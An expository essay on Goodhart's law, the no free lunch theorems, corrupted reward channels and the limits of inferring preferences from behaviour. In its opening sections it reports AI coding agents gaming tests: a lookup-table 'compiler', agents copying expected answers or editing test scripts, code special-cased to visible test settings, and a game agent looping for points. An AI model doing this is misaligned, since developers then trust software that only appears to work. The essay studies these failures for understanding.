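# Goodhart effects and the no free lunch limits of specifying objectives

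## What it means to optimise a stand-in for a goal

Goodhart's law is the observation, from economics, that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. Engineers who build optimising systems face the same problem. They cannot specify everything they care about, so they specify something close to it that a computer can score, and have the system maximise the score. Under the no free lunch theorems, no learning method beats the others across all possible problems without prior assumptions about the problem. These theorems matter here because the obvious way to fix a badly written objective is to learn a better one from data.

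### A program that passes its tests

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises software with little supervision. Developers cannot read everything these agents produce, so they rely on automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examines this arrangement with thirty programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, and keeps revising its code against them. The researchers then run hidden tests that the agent has never seen. For a database, the visible tests check the SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY commands one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them in a single query. The specification already requires the commands to work together, so a correct program passes both sets.

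Every model in the study could reach a near-perfect score on the visible tests. One of the resulting "compilers" was a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

The *true objective* is a function that scores outcomes by what the developers want, whether or not anyone could write it out. Here, the developers want software that meets the specification in real use. The *proxy objective*, or proxy, is the function that the system optimises instead, here the share of visible tests passed. *Misspecification* is any difference between the two functions. The lookup table is a case of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high proxy score through behaviour that does badly on the true objective.

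*Regret* is the amount of true value lost compared with the best policy available (a policy, for now, is just a way of behaving). Zhao and colleagues let the hidden pass rate $s_{test}$ stand for the true objective and report the gap $\Delta = s_{val} - s_{test}$, where $s_{val}$ is the visible pass rate. Each task comes with a reference program that passes every test, so the best attainable $s_{test}$ is 1, and

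$$\text{regret} = 1 - s_{test} = (1 - s_{val}) + \Delta.$$

When the visible score is close to 1, the gap nearly equals the regret. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, so its programs missed nearly half of the possible score on the hidden tests.

The hidden tests are themselves a stand-in for real use, though a better one. A large gap also does not necessarily mean that an agent exploited the tests as the lookup table did. Some programs failed because the agent had built each feature separately and the parts did not share data, which looks more like poor engineering. Zhao and colleagues also found larger gaps in weaker models, as one would expect if lack of skill explains much of the effect. Reward hacking is defined by behaviour, regardless of motive, so the term covers both kinds of failure.

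In *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for reward hacking, the agent works in a folder that holds both the test cases and the script that runs them. It can copy the expected answers into its program, have the program read them from the file, or edit the script so that everything passes. As a check, the researchers hold back a random 30 per cent of the cases, up to ten. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) records a subtler case from work on a date-handling library called Carbon. The agent noticed that the visible tests set the default conversion factors and expected calendar arithmetic, and it wrote a branch of the program around that configuration. A passing score doesn't show whether the patch is good or would break on settings that the visible tests don't cover.

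### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The economist Charles Goodhart made his remark in 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. His own account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), begins with the central banks of the early 1970s. They wanted to control inflation, and they set targets for the money supply because it was easier to manage. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting money) that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and volatile interest rates would account for some of that, but Goodhart noticed that the worst breakdowns were in the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. Chance cannot easily explain this, because an aggregate that had only looked steady by luck should afterwards have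 done about as well as the others, not worse.

Goodhart's law is that a statistical relationship observed in the past "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart describes it as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's more developed argument that people change their behaviour when the policy governing them changes. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of that argument but is a little broader, because it also covers how the authorities respond to the target. Once they have announced a target, they have a reason to overlook manipulation that lets them claim success. The biographical page *Charles Goodhart* gives another wording, from his book *Monetary Theory and Practice*. That version is narrower because it applies only to governments, and more absolute because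 it omits "tend to".

Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote this in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities. Her example was examinations, which distinguish less well between students the more everyone expects good results. McIntyre (2000), who traced the law's wordings, notes that she was following Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar sentence the year before.

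The psychologist Donald Campbell independently proposed a similar law. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Goodhart's remark concerns only the loss of a statistical relationship, but Campbell's law also covers damage to the activity itself. Campbell took an example from Soviet industry, where factories with a target for total weight made their heaviest items, such as the largest nails, and factories with a target for the number of items made the smallest. As a result, the factories produced nails that nobody needed, as well as bad statistics.

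His case from Texarkana, in the United States, resembles that of the coding agents. Private contractors taught disadvantaged children, and their pay depended on the children's gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test, and argued in their defence that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Most observers thought this scandalous, but the argument is hard to fault on the letter of the contract, because the contractors had optimised exactly what the schools had written down.

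Strathern's sentence doesn't specify when a measure will fail or how badly, and taken literally it is too strong. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a system that generates several answers and returns the one that scores highest on a learned proxy. Even with only four answers to choose from, this significantly improved the results as judged by human preferences, so the proxy was still useful as a target.

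Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, complain that writers use the term so broadly that its meaning is unclear. They define a *Goodhart effect* as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguish four mechanisms that can produce one. Here the term also covers a weakening or reversal of that relationship. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, describe later formal work that separates cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from cases where it does harm, a distinction the slogan does not make.

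Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, work out how badly a stand-in fails in one situation, where a prediction formula is fitted to honest data and then applied to people who can alter their characteristics at a cost. Suppose a lender scores applicants by multiplying each characteristic $j$ by a slope $b_j$ and summing the results. If costs are quadratic, an applicant who shifts a characteristic by $a_j$ gains $b_j a_j$ in score at a cost of $\tfrac{c}{2}a_j^2$. The best shift is then $a_j = b_j/c$, which raises the total score by $\sum_j b_j^2 / c$ with no change in creditworthiness. The error therefore grows with the sum of the squared slopes, which is the quantity penalised by ridge regression, a standard fitting method. If costs instead depend on the percentage by which people alter a characteristic, Hennessy and Goodhart find the standard penalties inappropriate.

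### The terms of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number, and adjusts itself to receive higher numbers. Its *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the policy assigns a probability to every possible continuation.

The *reward function* takes a situation and an action, or a complete answer, and returns a numerical score. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. If the reward function is the true objective, the regret of $\pi$ is $\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)$, which generalises the calculation for the coding agents. However, training maximises $J$ for whatever reward function the designers supplied.

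For many tasks, such as giving helpful answers, nobody can write a reward function. Developers instead collect human judgements, typically by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They then fit a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts those judgements, and use it as the proxy in training.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers start from a trained language model, gather judgements of its answers, fit the reward model to those judgements, and train the policy to score well on the reward model. The reward model is fitted to only a sample of answers, and it predicts the judgements of even those imperfectly. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022) starts from the premise that, because the proxy is imperfect, too much optimisation against it can reduce performance on the true objective.

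### Measuring how hard a system optimises

To say that a proxy has been optimised too much, we need a way to measure optimisation. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a procedure selects outcomes for a high proxy score. The simplest way to apply it is *best-of-n selection*, which draws $n$ answers from the starting policy, scores each with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. There is no pressure when $n = 1$, and the pressure increases with $n$.

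Counting candidates works only when the procedure has candidates to count. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so researchers use a more general measure, the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If $P$ is the distribution of answers before optimisation and $Q$ the distribution afterwards,

$$D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\log \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right].$$

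The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as $Q$ gives more probability to answers that were rare under $P$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In a simple case from OpenAI, the procedure keeps sampling until an answer falls inside a chosen subset, and the divergence is the negative logarithm of that subset's original probability. If the subset is the top one per cent of answers, the divergence is $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6 nats.

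The divergence of best-of-n selection follows from a short argument. Rank all possible answers by proxy score and give each a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. Under the starting policy $u$ is spread evenly. The best of $n$ draws lies below a given $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner's percentile has density $nu^{n-1}$. The original density was 1 everywhere, so the ratio inside the logarithm is just $nu^{n-1}$, and

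$$D_{KL} = \mathbb{E}[\log (n u^{n-1})] = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ under the winner's density. For $n = 100$ this gives $4.605 - 0.990$, or about 3.6 nats. That is less than the 4.6 nats of the strict one-per-cent rule, since the best of a hundred draws misses the top one per cent about 37 per cent of the time. For $n = 4$ the figure is 0.64 nats and for $n = 10{,}000$ it is 8.2, so the divergence rises slowly while the cost of sampling rises in proportion to $n$.

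The argument depends on percentiles being continuous, with no ties. Real policies can produce the same answer more than once, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. The bound can be loose. If a policy has two equally likely answers, best-of-100 almost always returns the better one, so the divergence is about $\log 2$, or 0.7 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The formula is a good approximation for long texts, where no single answer has much probability.

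KL divergence measures distance travelled in any direction, including movement that doesn't improve the proxy score. Two procedures can reach the same divergence by different routes and end with different true scores. The route also mattered for the coding agents. One search strategy that Zhao and colleagues tried keeps whichever version of the program has the best visible score so far, much as best-of-n does. With Codex, OpenAI's agent, this strategy produced the largest gap between visible and hidden scores. With the open-source agent OpenCode, it did better on the hidden tests than a branching search. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap for any of the agents, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

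If the visible tests had captured everything the developers wanted, optimising for them would have done no harm. It therefore matters whether anyone can specify a correct objective, either by writing it out or by learning it from data. If the objective is incorrect, we also need to know what happens when it is optimised, and how the damage depends on the size of the error and the strength of the optimisation.

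## What the no free lunch theorems prove and assume

A system that learns an objective from data has to use the outcomes people have judged to infer scores for the rest. The no free lunch theorems limit what anyone can guarantee about such inferences. One theorem covers search, where an algorithm looks for a high-scoring point, and another covers supervised learning, where it predicts labels after seeing labelled examples. The search version is easier to check by hand.

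### Searching three points

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set $X$ of points and a finite set $Y$ of values. A problem is a function $f$ that assigns a value to every point, so there are $|Y|^{|X|}$ possible problems. A search algorithm uses the points queried so far, and their values, to choose a new point to query. Wolpert and Macready prove that any two such algorithms perform equally well after the same number of queries, on average over all the functions.

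Suppose there are three points, A, B and C, each with a value of 0 or 1, and the goal is to find a 1 within two queries. There are eight functions:

| Values at A, B, C | Query A, then B | Query C, then B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | fails | fails |
| 0, 0, 1 | fails | finds a 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | finds a 1 | fails |
| 1, 0, 1 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |
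| 1, 1, 0 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |

Both strategies succeed on six of the eight functions. A strategy that chose its second point based on the first value would also succeed on six.

To see why, count the functions. The first query can't depend on any data, so a given algorithm always starts at the same point, and half of the functions have a 0 there. The value at that point may determine the next query, but any unvisited point has a 0 in half of the functions that remain. Each of the four possible records (00, 01, 10 and 11) therefore comes from exactly two functions, and only 00 is a failure. In general, every list of $m$ values comes from $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ functions, whichever algorithm made the queries. In Wolpert and Macready's notation, slightly simplified,

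$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where $d$ is a list of $m$ values and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are any two algorithms.

The result depends on how Wolpert and Macready measure performance. They count only queries of new points, because an algorithm that queried A twice would find a 1 in only four of the eight functions. They judge an algorithm by the values it finds and ignore its running time. Under these rules, hill climbing (moving to the best neighbouring point) is no better on average at finding a maximum than hill descending, and neither beats picking points at random.

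An algorithm can still do well on the problems it actually meets. Suppose we know that the values never fall as we go from A to C. Only 000, 001, 011 and 111 are then possible. Querying C and then B succeeds on three of these, while querying A and then B succeeds on two. On the other four functions the scores are three and four, which brings both totals back to six. If $P(f)$ is the probability of meeting the function $f$, and $\Phi(f, a)$ measures how well algorithm $a$ does on it, the expected performance is

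$$\sum_f P(f)\,\Phi(f, a).$$

Wolpert and Macready interpret this sum geometrically, as how closely the algorithm is aligned with the problems. They suggest that years of research on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) produced algorithms aligned with the instances that researchers care about.

Structure in the problems helps a designer only if it makes some searches better than others and the designer builds that knowledge into the algorithm. Knowing only that exactly one of the three points has a 1 rules out five of the eight functions, but any two queries still find the 1 in two of the remaining three cases. All searches also do equally well on any set of functions made up of all the rearrangements of one list of values.

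### Predicting unseen labels

Wolpert (1996) published the supervised-learning result in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) state a simple version of it in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. Here $X$ is the set of possible inputs, $Y$ the set of labels and $f$ the true labelling. The algorithm receives the labels of some inputs and predicts the rest, and its error is the fraction of unseen inputs it gets wrong.

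A *prior* is the weight that each hypothesis has before any data come in. A uniform prior gives every possible labelling the same weight, and under it every algorithm has an expected error of

$$\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}.$$

The proof starts with any unseen input $x$. Among the labellings that agree with the training data, each possible label for $x$ occurs equally often, because the labels of other inputs don't constrain it. Each label therefore has probability $1/|Y|$, and any guess is wrong with probability $1 - 1/|Y|$. The error on the whole unseen set is the average over such guesses, so its expected value is also $1 - 1/|Y|$. This is one half with two labels, and 25/26, or about 96 per cent, for handwriting with 26 letters.

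*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the result with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl may be hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone tries six kinds and dislikes them all. There are four possible combinations of like and dislike for the other two kinds, and any prediction is entirely right under one of them, half right under two and entirely wrong under one. Averaged over the four, the error is one half, even though all six results point the same way.

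As with search, the result depends on the scoring rule. Wolpert scores methods only on inputs they have not seen, because a method could get the seen ones right by memorising them. Wolpert also found that the equality does not hold under some other measures of error, such as squared error. If the labels are 0 and 1, a guess of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, while a guess of 0 or 1 has a squared error of 0.5 on average. A method that always guesses 0.5 therefore does better than one that guesses 0 or 1, although it involves no learning.

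### The uniform prior and the case for simplicity

The main objection is that a uniform prior treats the world as noise. Lattimore and Hutter point out that if the sky has been blue for a thousand years, a uniform prior over its future colours makes green as likely as blue tomorrow. Nobody reasons like this, and if the theorems hold only in a world where learning is impossible, we should expect every learner to do equally badly there.

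We can make this objection precise with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. For a string $x$,

$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\},$$

where $U$ is a fixed computer that can run any program and $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. A string of a million ones has low complexity, since a very short program prints it. The results of a million coin tosses would probably need a program about a million bits long. Changing the programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, but compressing a file gives an upper bound.

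Nearly all strings are close to incompressible. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-k+1}$ programs of at most $n-k$ bits, so the fraction of strings that compress by at least $k$ bits is below $2^{1-k}$. For $k = 20$, this bound is about one in half a million. A uniform prior over labellings therefore puts almost all its weight on labellings with no pattern.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) derive another no free lunch theorem from this fact. We can reconstruct a list of labels from a classifier and the corrections to its predictions. If the classifier predicts better than chance, the corrections take fewer bits to store than the labels. Random labels don't compress, so this saving can't be much more than the length of the classifier. With a million random yes-or-no labels,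 a classifier of 10,000 bits can save only about 0.01 bits per label. To fit random labels closely, a program has to be about as long as the list of labels, like the lookup-table compiler that Zhao and colleagues found.

A *simplicity prior* gives each hypothesis $h$ a weight of about $2^{-K(h)}$, so each extra bit of program length halves the weight. For example, one hypothesis is that the sky is always blue, and another is that it is blue for 365,000 days and green from then on. A program for the changing sky has to include the date of the change, and a typical number of that size takes 19 binary digits. Its weight is therefore smaller by a factor of roughly $2^{19}$, or half a million. Both hypotheses fit a thousand years of blue skies equally well, so the preference for the first comes entirely from the prior.

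Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, credit this approach to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 turned Occam's razor into a formal method of prediction. They think it arguably solves the problem of formalising induction. Lattimore and Hutter prove only that under a simplicity prior some algorithm beats chance on large enough problems, a result they call "extremely weak".

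Their other result is more useful. It concerns an algorithm that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its training data. Suppose the algorithm receives the labels of a small random fraction $\theta$ of $n$ inputs, and the list of inputs is itself easy to describe. The error on the unseen inputs is then below roughly

$$\frac{2K(f)}{\theta n}.$$

If the true labelling takes 1,000 bits to describe and the algorithm receives 50,000 labels out of a million, the bound is 4 per cent, ignoring constants of a few hundred bits. The bound holds for each labelling separately, so it doesn't require the assumption that labellings are drawn from a simplicity prior. However, it is useless for complex labellings. The algorithm is also incomputable, though a standard compression program might approximate it.

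Lattimore and Hutter also show that the choice of training examples matters. Suppose we label each of the sixteen binary strings from 0000 to 1111 with its first digit. If the training data are the first eight strings, every label is 0, so the simplest consistent rule labels every string 0 and is wrong about the other eight. A random choice of training strings would almost certainly have avoided this. A reward model may have a similar problem, because it is trained on judgements of one policy's answers, and optimisation then moves the policy towards other answers.

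### Whether the assumption needs a defence

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform prior as a tool for comparing algorithms and never recommended it. In his view, Lattimore and Hutter simply assumed a different prior and showed that some algorithms do better under it, as the theorems would lead one to expect. He had already argued in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that anyone who fits a hypothesis to training data relies on an assumption about the physical universe.

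Wolpert's favourite example is *cross-validation*, the standard way to choose between learning methods. The researcher holds back part of the data, fits each method to the rest, and keeps the method that best predicts the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but keeps the method that predicts worst. Under a uniform prior, the two procedures do equally well on unseen cases. No scientist would use anti-cross-validation, but Wolpert observes that nobody has written down the assumption that rules it out. Judging methods by hidden tests, the usual practice and the one Zhao and colleagues followed with their coding agents, depends on the same unstated assumption.

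Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every learner needs an assumption but reject the claim that all learners are equally justified. Wolpert argued in his 1996 paper that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the real distribution of problems suits it. He added that the uniform prior is not atypical, since as many priors favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument weights all priors equally instead of all problems, and that Wolpert has justified neither weighting. They also question whether the universe has any objective distribution over learning problems.

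They defend a weaker claim that needs no prior. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. I think this is the version worth keeping, since it still rules out a universal learner and doesn't depend on treating the world as noise.

It also shows that a set of human judgements can't by itself determine how to score answers that nobody has judged.

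Many standard methods are designed to use a *model* as well as data. A model here is a set of candidate hypotheses supplied by the user, and the method picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. For suitable models and enough data, learning theory guarantees that this choice will be nearly as good as the best candidate in the set, which doesn't help if every candidate is bad. A method that picked the candidate with the most errors would have no such guarantee, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that some methods are better justified than others, relative to a model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same distinction and adds that no model has an absolute justification.

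Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that one broad assumption, a bias toward simplicity, suits a wide range of real problems. They used trained networks to compress the labels of image datasets and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, which would be impossible if the labels were random. They also rearranged tabular data, such as records of advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to small networks designed for vision. The networks predicted well even though these images had no spatial structure, and the networks' bias toward simple solutions could account for nearly all of this success.

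Language models are similarly biased toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas and found that the probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its formula. Even untrained versions of GPT-2, with random parameters, favoured simple repeating sequences. The datasets may overstate how orderly the world is, since people tend to collect and share data they expect to contain a pattern. Still, the results make it hard to argue that every new problem needs its own specially designed learner.

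Goldblum and colleagues go further and argue that the no free lunch theorems should play no part in discussions of which assumptions to build into a model. That doesn't follow from their evidence. They have shown that assuming simplicity works well in many settings, which is consistent with Wolpert's point that some assumption is necessary. Someone who wants to learn an objective still needs to know whether simplicity is the right assumption about human judgements, and experiments on flight delays don't settle that.

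### Correct objectives and average performance

Both theorems measure an algorithm's success with the same function it works on. Wolpert and Macready score a search by the values of $f$ at the points it queried, and the supervised version counts errors against the same labelling that supplied the training data. Neither theorem includes a second function for what the designers wanted. If a reward model learns from human ratings, the supervised theorem concerns how well it predicts further ratings. Even a perfect predictor could be a misspecified objective if the raters make systematic mistakes. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, accordingly list the no free lunch theorems separately from Goodhart's law, which they mark as unproven, and from the theorems on corrupted rewards and on inferring preferences.

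Goldblum and colleagues calculated that even if a researcher tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best, with probability above 99 per cent the winner's error on new examples will exceed its measured error by less than 3.4 percentage points. A large random sample protects against chance errors in a measure, but it can't correct a measure of the wrong thing. The calculation assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the held-back ones and that the researcher fixed the list of models in advance. Neither condition held for the coding agents studied by Zhao and colleagues, who found gaps of more than 40 points with Claude Code.

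The theorems also concern average performance, and they don't predict that optimisation will do harm. In the three-point example, one query finds a value of 1 in four of the eight functions, two queries do so in six, and three in seven. More search never makes the best value found worse, whereas under a Goodhart effect the true score can fall as the search continues.

To represent that, we add a true objective $g$ to the example. The algorithm queries values of the proxy $f$ and returns the queried point where $f$ is highest, and the true score is the value of $g$ at that point. If $g$ is the same as $f$, the average true score after one, two and three queries is 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. If $g$ is the exact opposite, $1 - f$, the averages are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so each further query lowers the average true score. If we instead average over all eight possible functions $g$, independently of $f$, the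 average true score is 1/2 however many queries the algorithm makes. So if we know nothing about how the proxy relates to the true objective, we should expect optimisation to be useless on average. To predict harm, we need a specific assumption about how the two functions differ.

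## Why rewards and behaviour alone cannot reveal an objective

A proxy is useful only if it is connected to the true objective. An agent could try to find that connection by receiving rewards in many situations and reasoning about which of them to believe, or by ignoring the rewards and watching what people do. Short proofs show that neither source of evidence is enough without further assumptions.

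### Two worlds with the same rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe an agent that moves among a finite number of states. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which represents the true objective. A corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

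The observed reward is a proxy for the true reward. For example, a household robot's reward sensor might short-circuit in the shower, so that the robot observes the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is. Ordinary noise would average out over repeated visits, but the shower gives the same false reading every time. The same distinction between observed and true reward applies to a boat-racing game in which an agent scored highly by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

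Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its worst-case regret, the largest regret it could have in any world it might be in.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, with observed rewards of 1 and 0, and the agent can choose its state at every step. These rewards may be correct, or corruption may have swapped them, so that A is truly worth 0 and B is truly worth 1. The agent sees the same thing in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a share $p$ of its time in A, its regret per step is $1-p$ if the rewards are correct and $p$ if they are swapped. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. An agent that chooses its state by a fair coin toss at every step has a worst-case regret of one half per step, while one that always chooses A has a worst-case regret of 1.

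The general proof uses the same trick. For any world with true reward $\dot R$ and corruption $C$, the mirror world has true reward $1 - \dot R(s)$ and a corruption function that first undoes the reversal and then applies $C$. The observed rewards are identical. Suppose that a policy earns a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world, where the best and worst possible totals are $M$ and $m$. In the mirror world it earns $t - G$, and the best possible total is $t - m$. Its regrets in the two worlds are therefore

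$$M - G \quad\text{and}\quad (t - m) - (t - G) = G - m.$$

The two regrets add up to $M - m$, the most that any policy could lose in the original world, so one of them is at least half of that. If we pick the world where $M - m$ is largest, we get the theorem that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

Caution doesn't help the robot, because if it leaves the shower to bake cakes, the reward for cakes might be false and the reward for showering real. Knowledge that ruled out this reversed case would help. If the designers of the two-state example could guarantee that the observed reward in A was accurate, the agent could stay there and lose nothing, whatever the true reward in B was.

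### When only a few rewards are false

Everitt and colleagues find the theorem unsurprising, because the observed reward has no connection with the true one if every corruption is possible. They therefore try much stronger assumptions, under which only a limited number of states are corrupt and the agent may know of some safe states, where the observed reward is always correct. They also assume that the agent can never get trapped, that it can stay in any state it likes, and that high rewards are common among the remaining, "risky" states. Under these assumptions they consider an agent that maximises the observed reward, and a Bayesian agent that tries to maximise the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence about it.

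With $n$ risky states, both agents can still lose $1 - 1/n$ per step in the long run. Suppose there are ten such states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The Bayesian agent may judge a reading of 1 to be probably false and settle on the state that shows 0.8. But there is a possible world in which that state is truly worth 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 is worth 1. Only two of the ten readings are false, and further exploration can't reveal which. The agent earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1. A similar world exists for any other state it might have preferred.

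This result concerns the worst case. If the agent's prior matched how often such worlds occur, the agent would do as well on average as the evidence allows. But the observed rewards can't correct a prior that is wrong about where the corruption lies. Everitt and colleagues get better results by giving the agent feedback about states it is not in, or by making it choose at random among high-scoring options.

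Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, make an assumption about what corruption looks like. They suppose that the true reward changes gradually, so that

$$|\dot R(x) - \dot R(y)| \le d(x, y)$$

for any two states, where $d$ is a distance that the designer supplies. They also suppose that corrupt states break this rule more badly than honest ones. An algorithm can then rank the states by how badly they break it, and discard them in that order until no violations remain.

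They tested this on a five-by-five grid where the true reward rises from 6 to 10 as the agent nears the goal. Two corners show a reward of 11 although their true reward is 6, and the neighbouring cells show only 6 or 7. An agent trained on the observed rewards went straight to one of these corners and earned a true total of 48. An agent using the detection algorithm earned 64, as much as one trained on the true rewards, though it needed about 1.8 times as many episodes. It also earned 64 on a second grid with corrupt cells along the best route, a case their optimality guarantee didn't cover.

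The assumption works because it excludes the mirror world, where nearly every reward is false but most of them still vary smoothly. For the same reason, the algorithm can't detect smooth errors. For example, if human raters tend to prefer confident answers, the error presumably grows gradually with confidence, so there is no spike for the algorithm to detect.

### Behaviour as the product of a planner and a reward

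*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, without a reward signal. This is difficult because people make mistakes, so their actions depend on both what they want and how well they choose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person's reward function $R$ separately from their *planner* $p$, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The person follows the policy $\pi = p(R)$, and the observer has to infer $R$ from $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann make this easier by assuming that the observer already knows $\pi$ completely, and so can predict what the person would do in any situation.

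Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner for which $p(R) = \pi$. One such planner returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. An assistant that maximises its best guess is in the same position as the robot in the shower, and Armstrong and Mindermann carry over the half-maximal bound on regret. They see the result as an instance of David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

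More observation wouldn't help here, because the observer already knows what the person would do in every environment. Watching someone in enough different environments can resolve much of the uncertainty about their reward function if we know that they are rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a hand of poker as an example. Alice holds two kings, and with the shared cards she has a full house of three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of the 990 pairs of cards he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and whoever has the better cards wins the money.

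Alice may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two reward functions are opposites in this hand, so if Bob does turn over two tens, her call was a mistake under the first and a success under the second. The table adds three stranger explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. In these, $p_\pi$ is the planner that ignores its reward function and returns $\pi$, $p_g$ is a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and $R_\pi$ gives 1 to the action the policy takes and 0 to all others.

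| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What an assistant maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Judges Bob's hand by the odds and acts on it | Help her win |
| To lose to Bob | Judges Bob's hand by his manner and acts on it | Help her lose |
| Nothing: $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Follows a fixed rule | Anything, since all outcomes score 0 |
| To do exactly what she does: $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | Takes the action with the highest reward | Keep her behaviour as it is |
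| Not to do what she does: $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Make her do something else |

You can predict Alice's next move from any row, but the choice of row matters when an assistant acts on her behalf, especially where she would do badly on her own.

### Simplicity and the sign of a reward

The degenerate explanations seem absurd, and we might expect a simplicity prior to get rid of them, just as it penalised the hypothesis that the sky will turn green after 365,000 days. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it won't. If we have a program for any planner and reward function that fit Alice's behaviour, we need only a few more bits to run one on the other and produce her policy. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But if we have a program for the policy, we also need only a few more bits to produce a degenerate pair. For example,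 to compute $R_\pi$ we run the policy and check whether its output matches the action. Up to small constants,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \approx K(\pi) \lesssim K(p, R)$$

for every pair that fits, and the same holds for the other two degenerate pairs.

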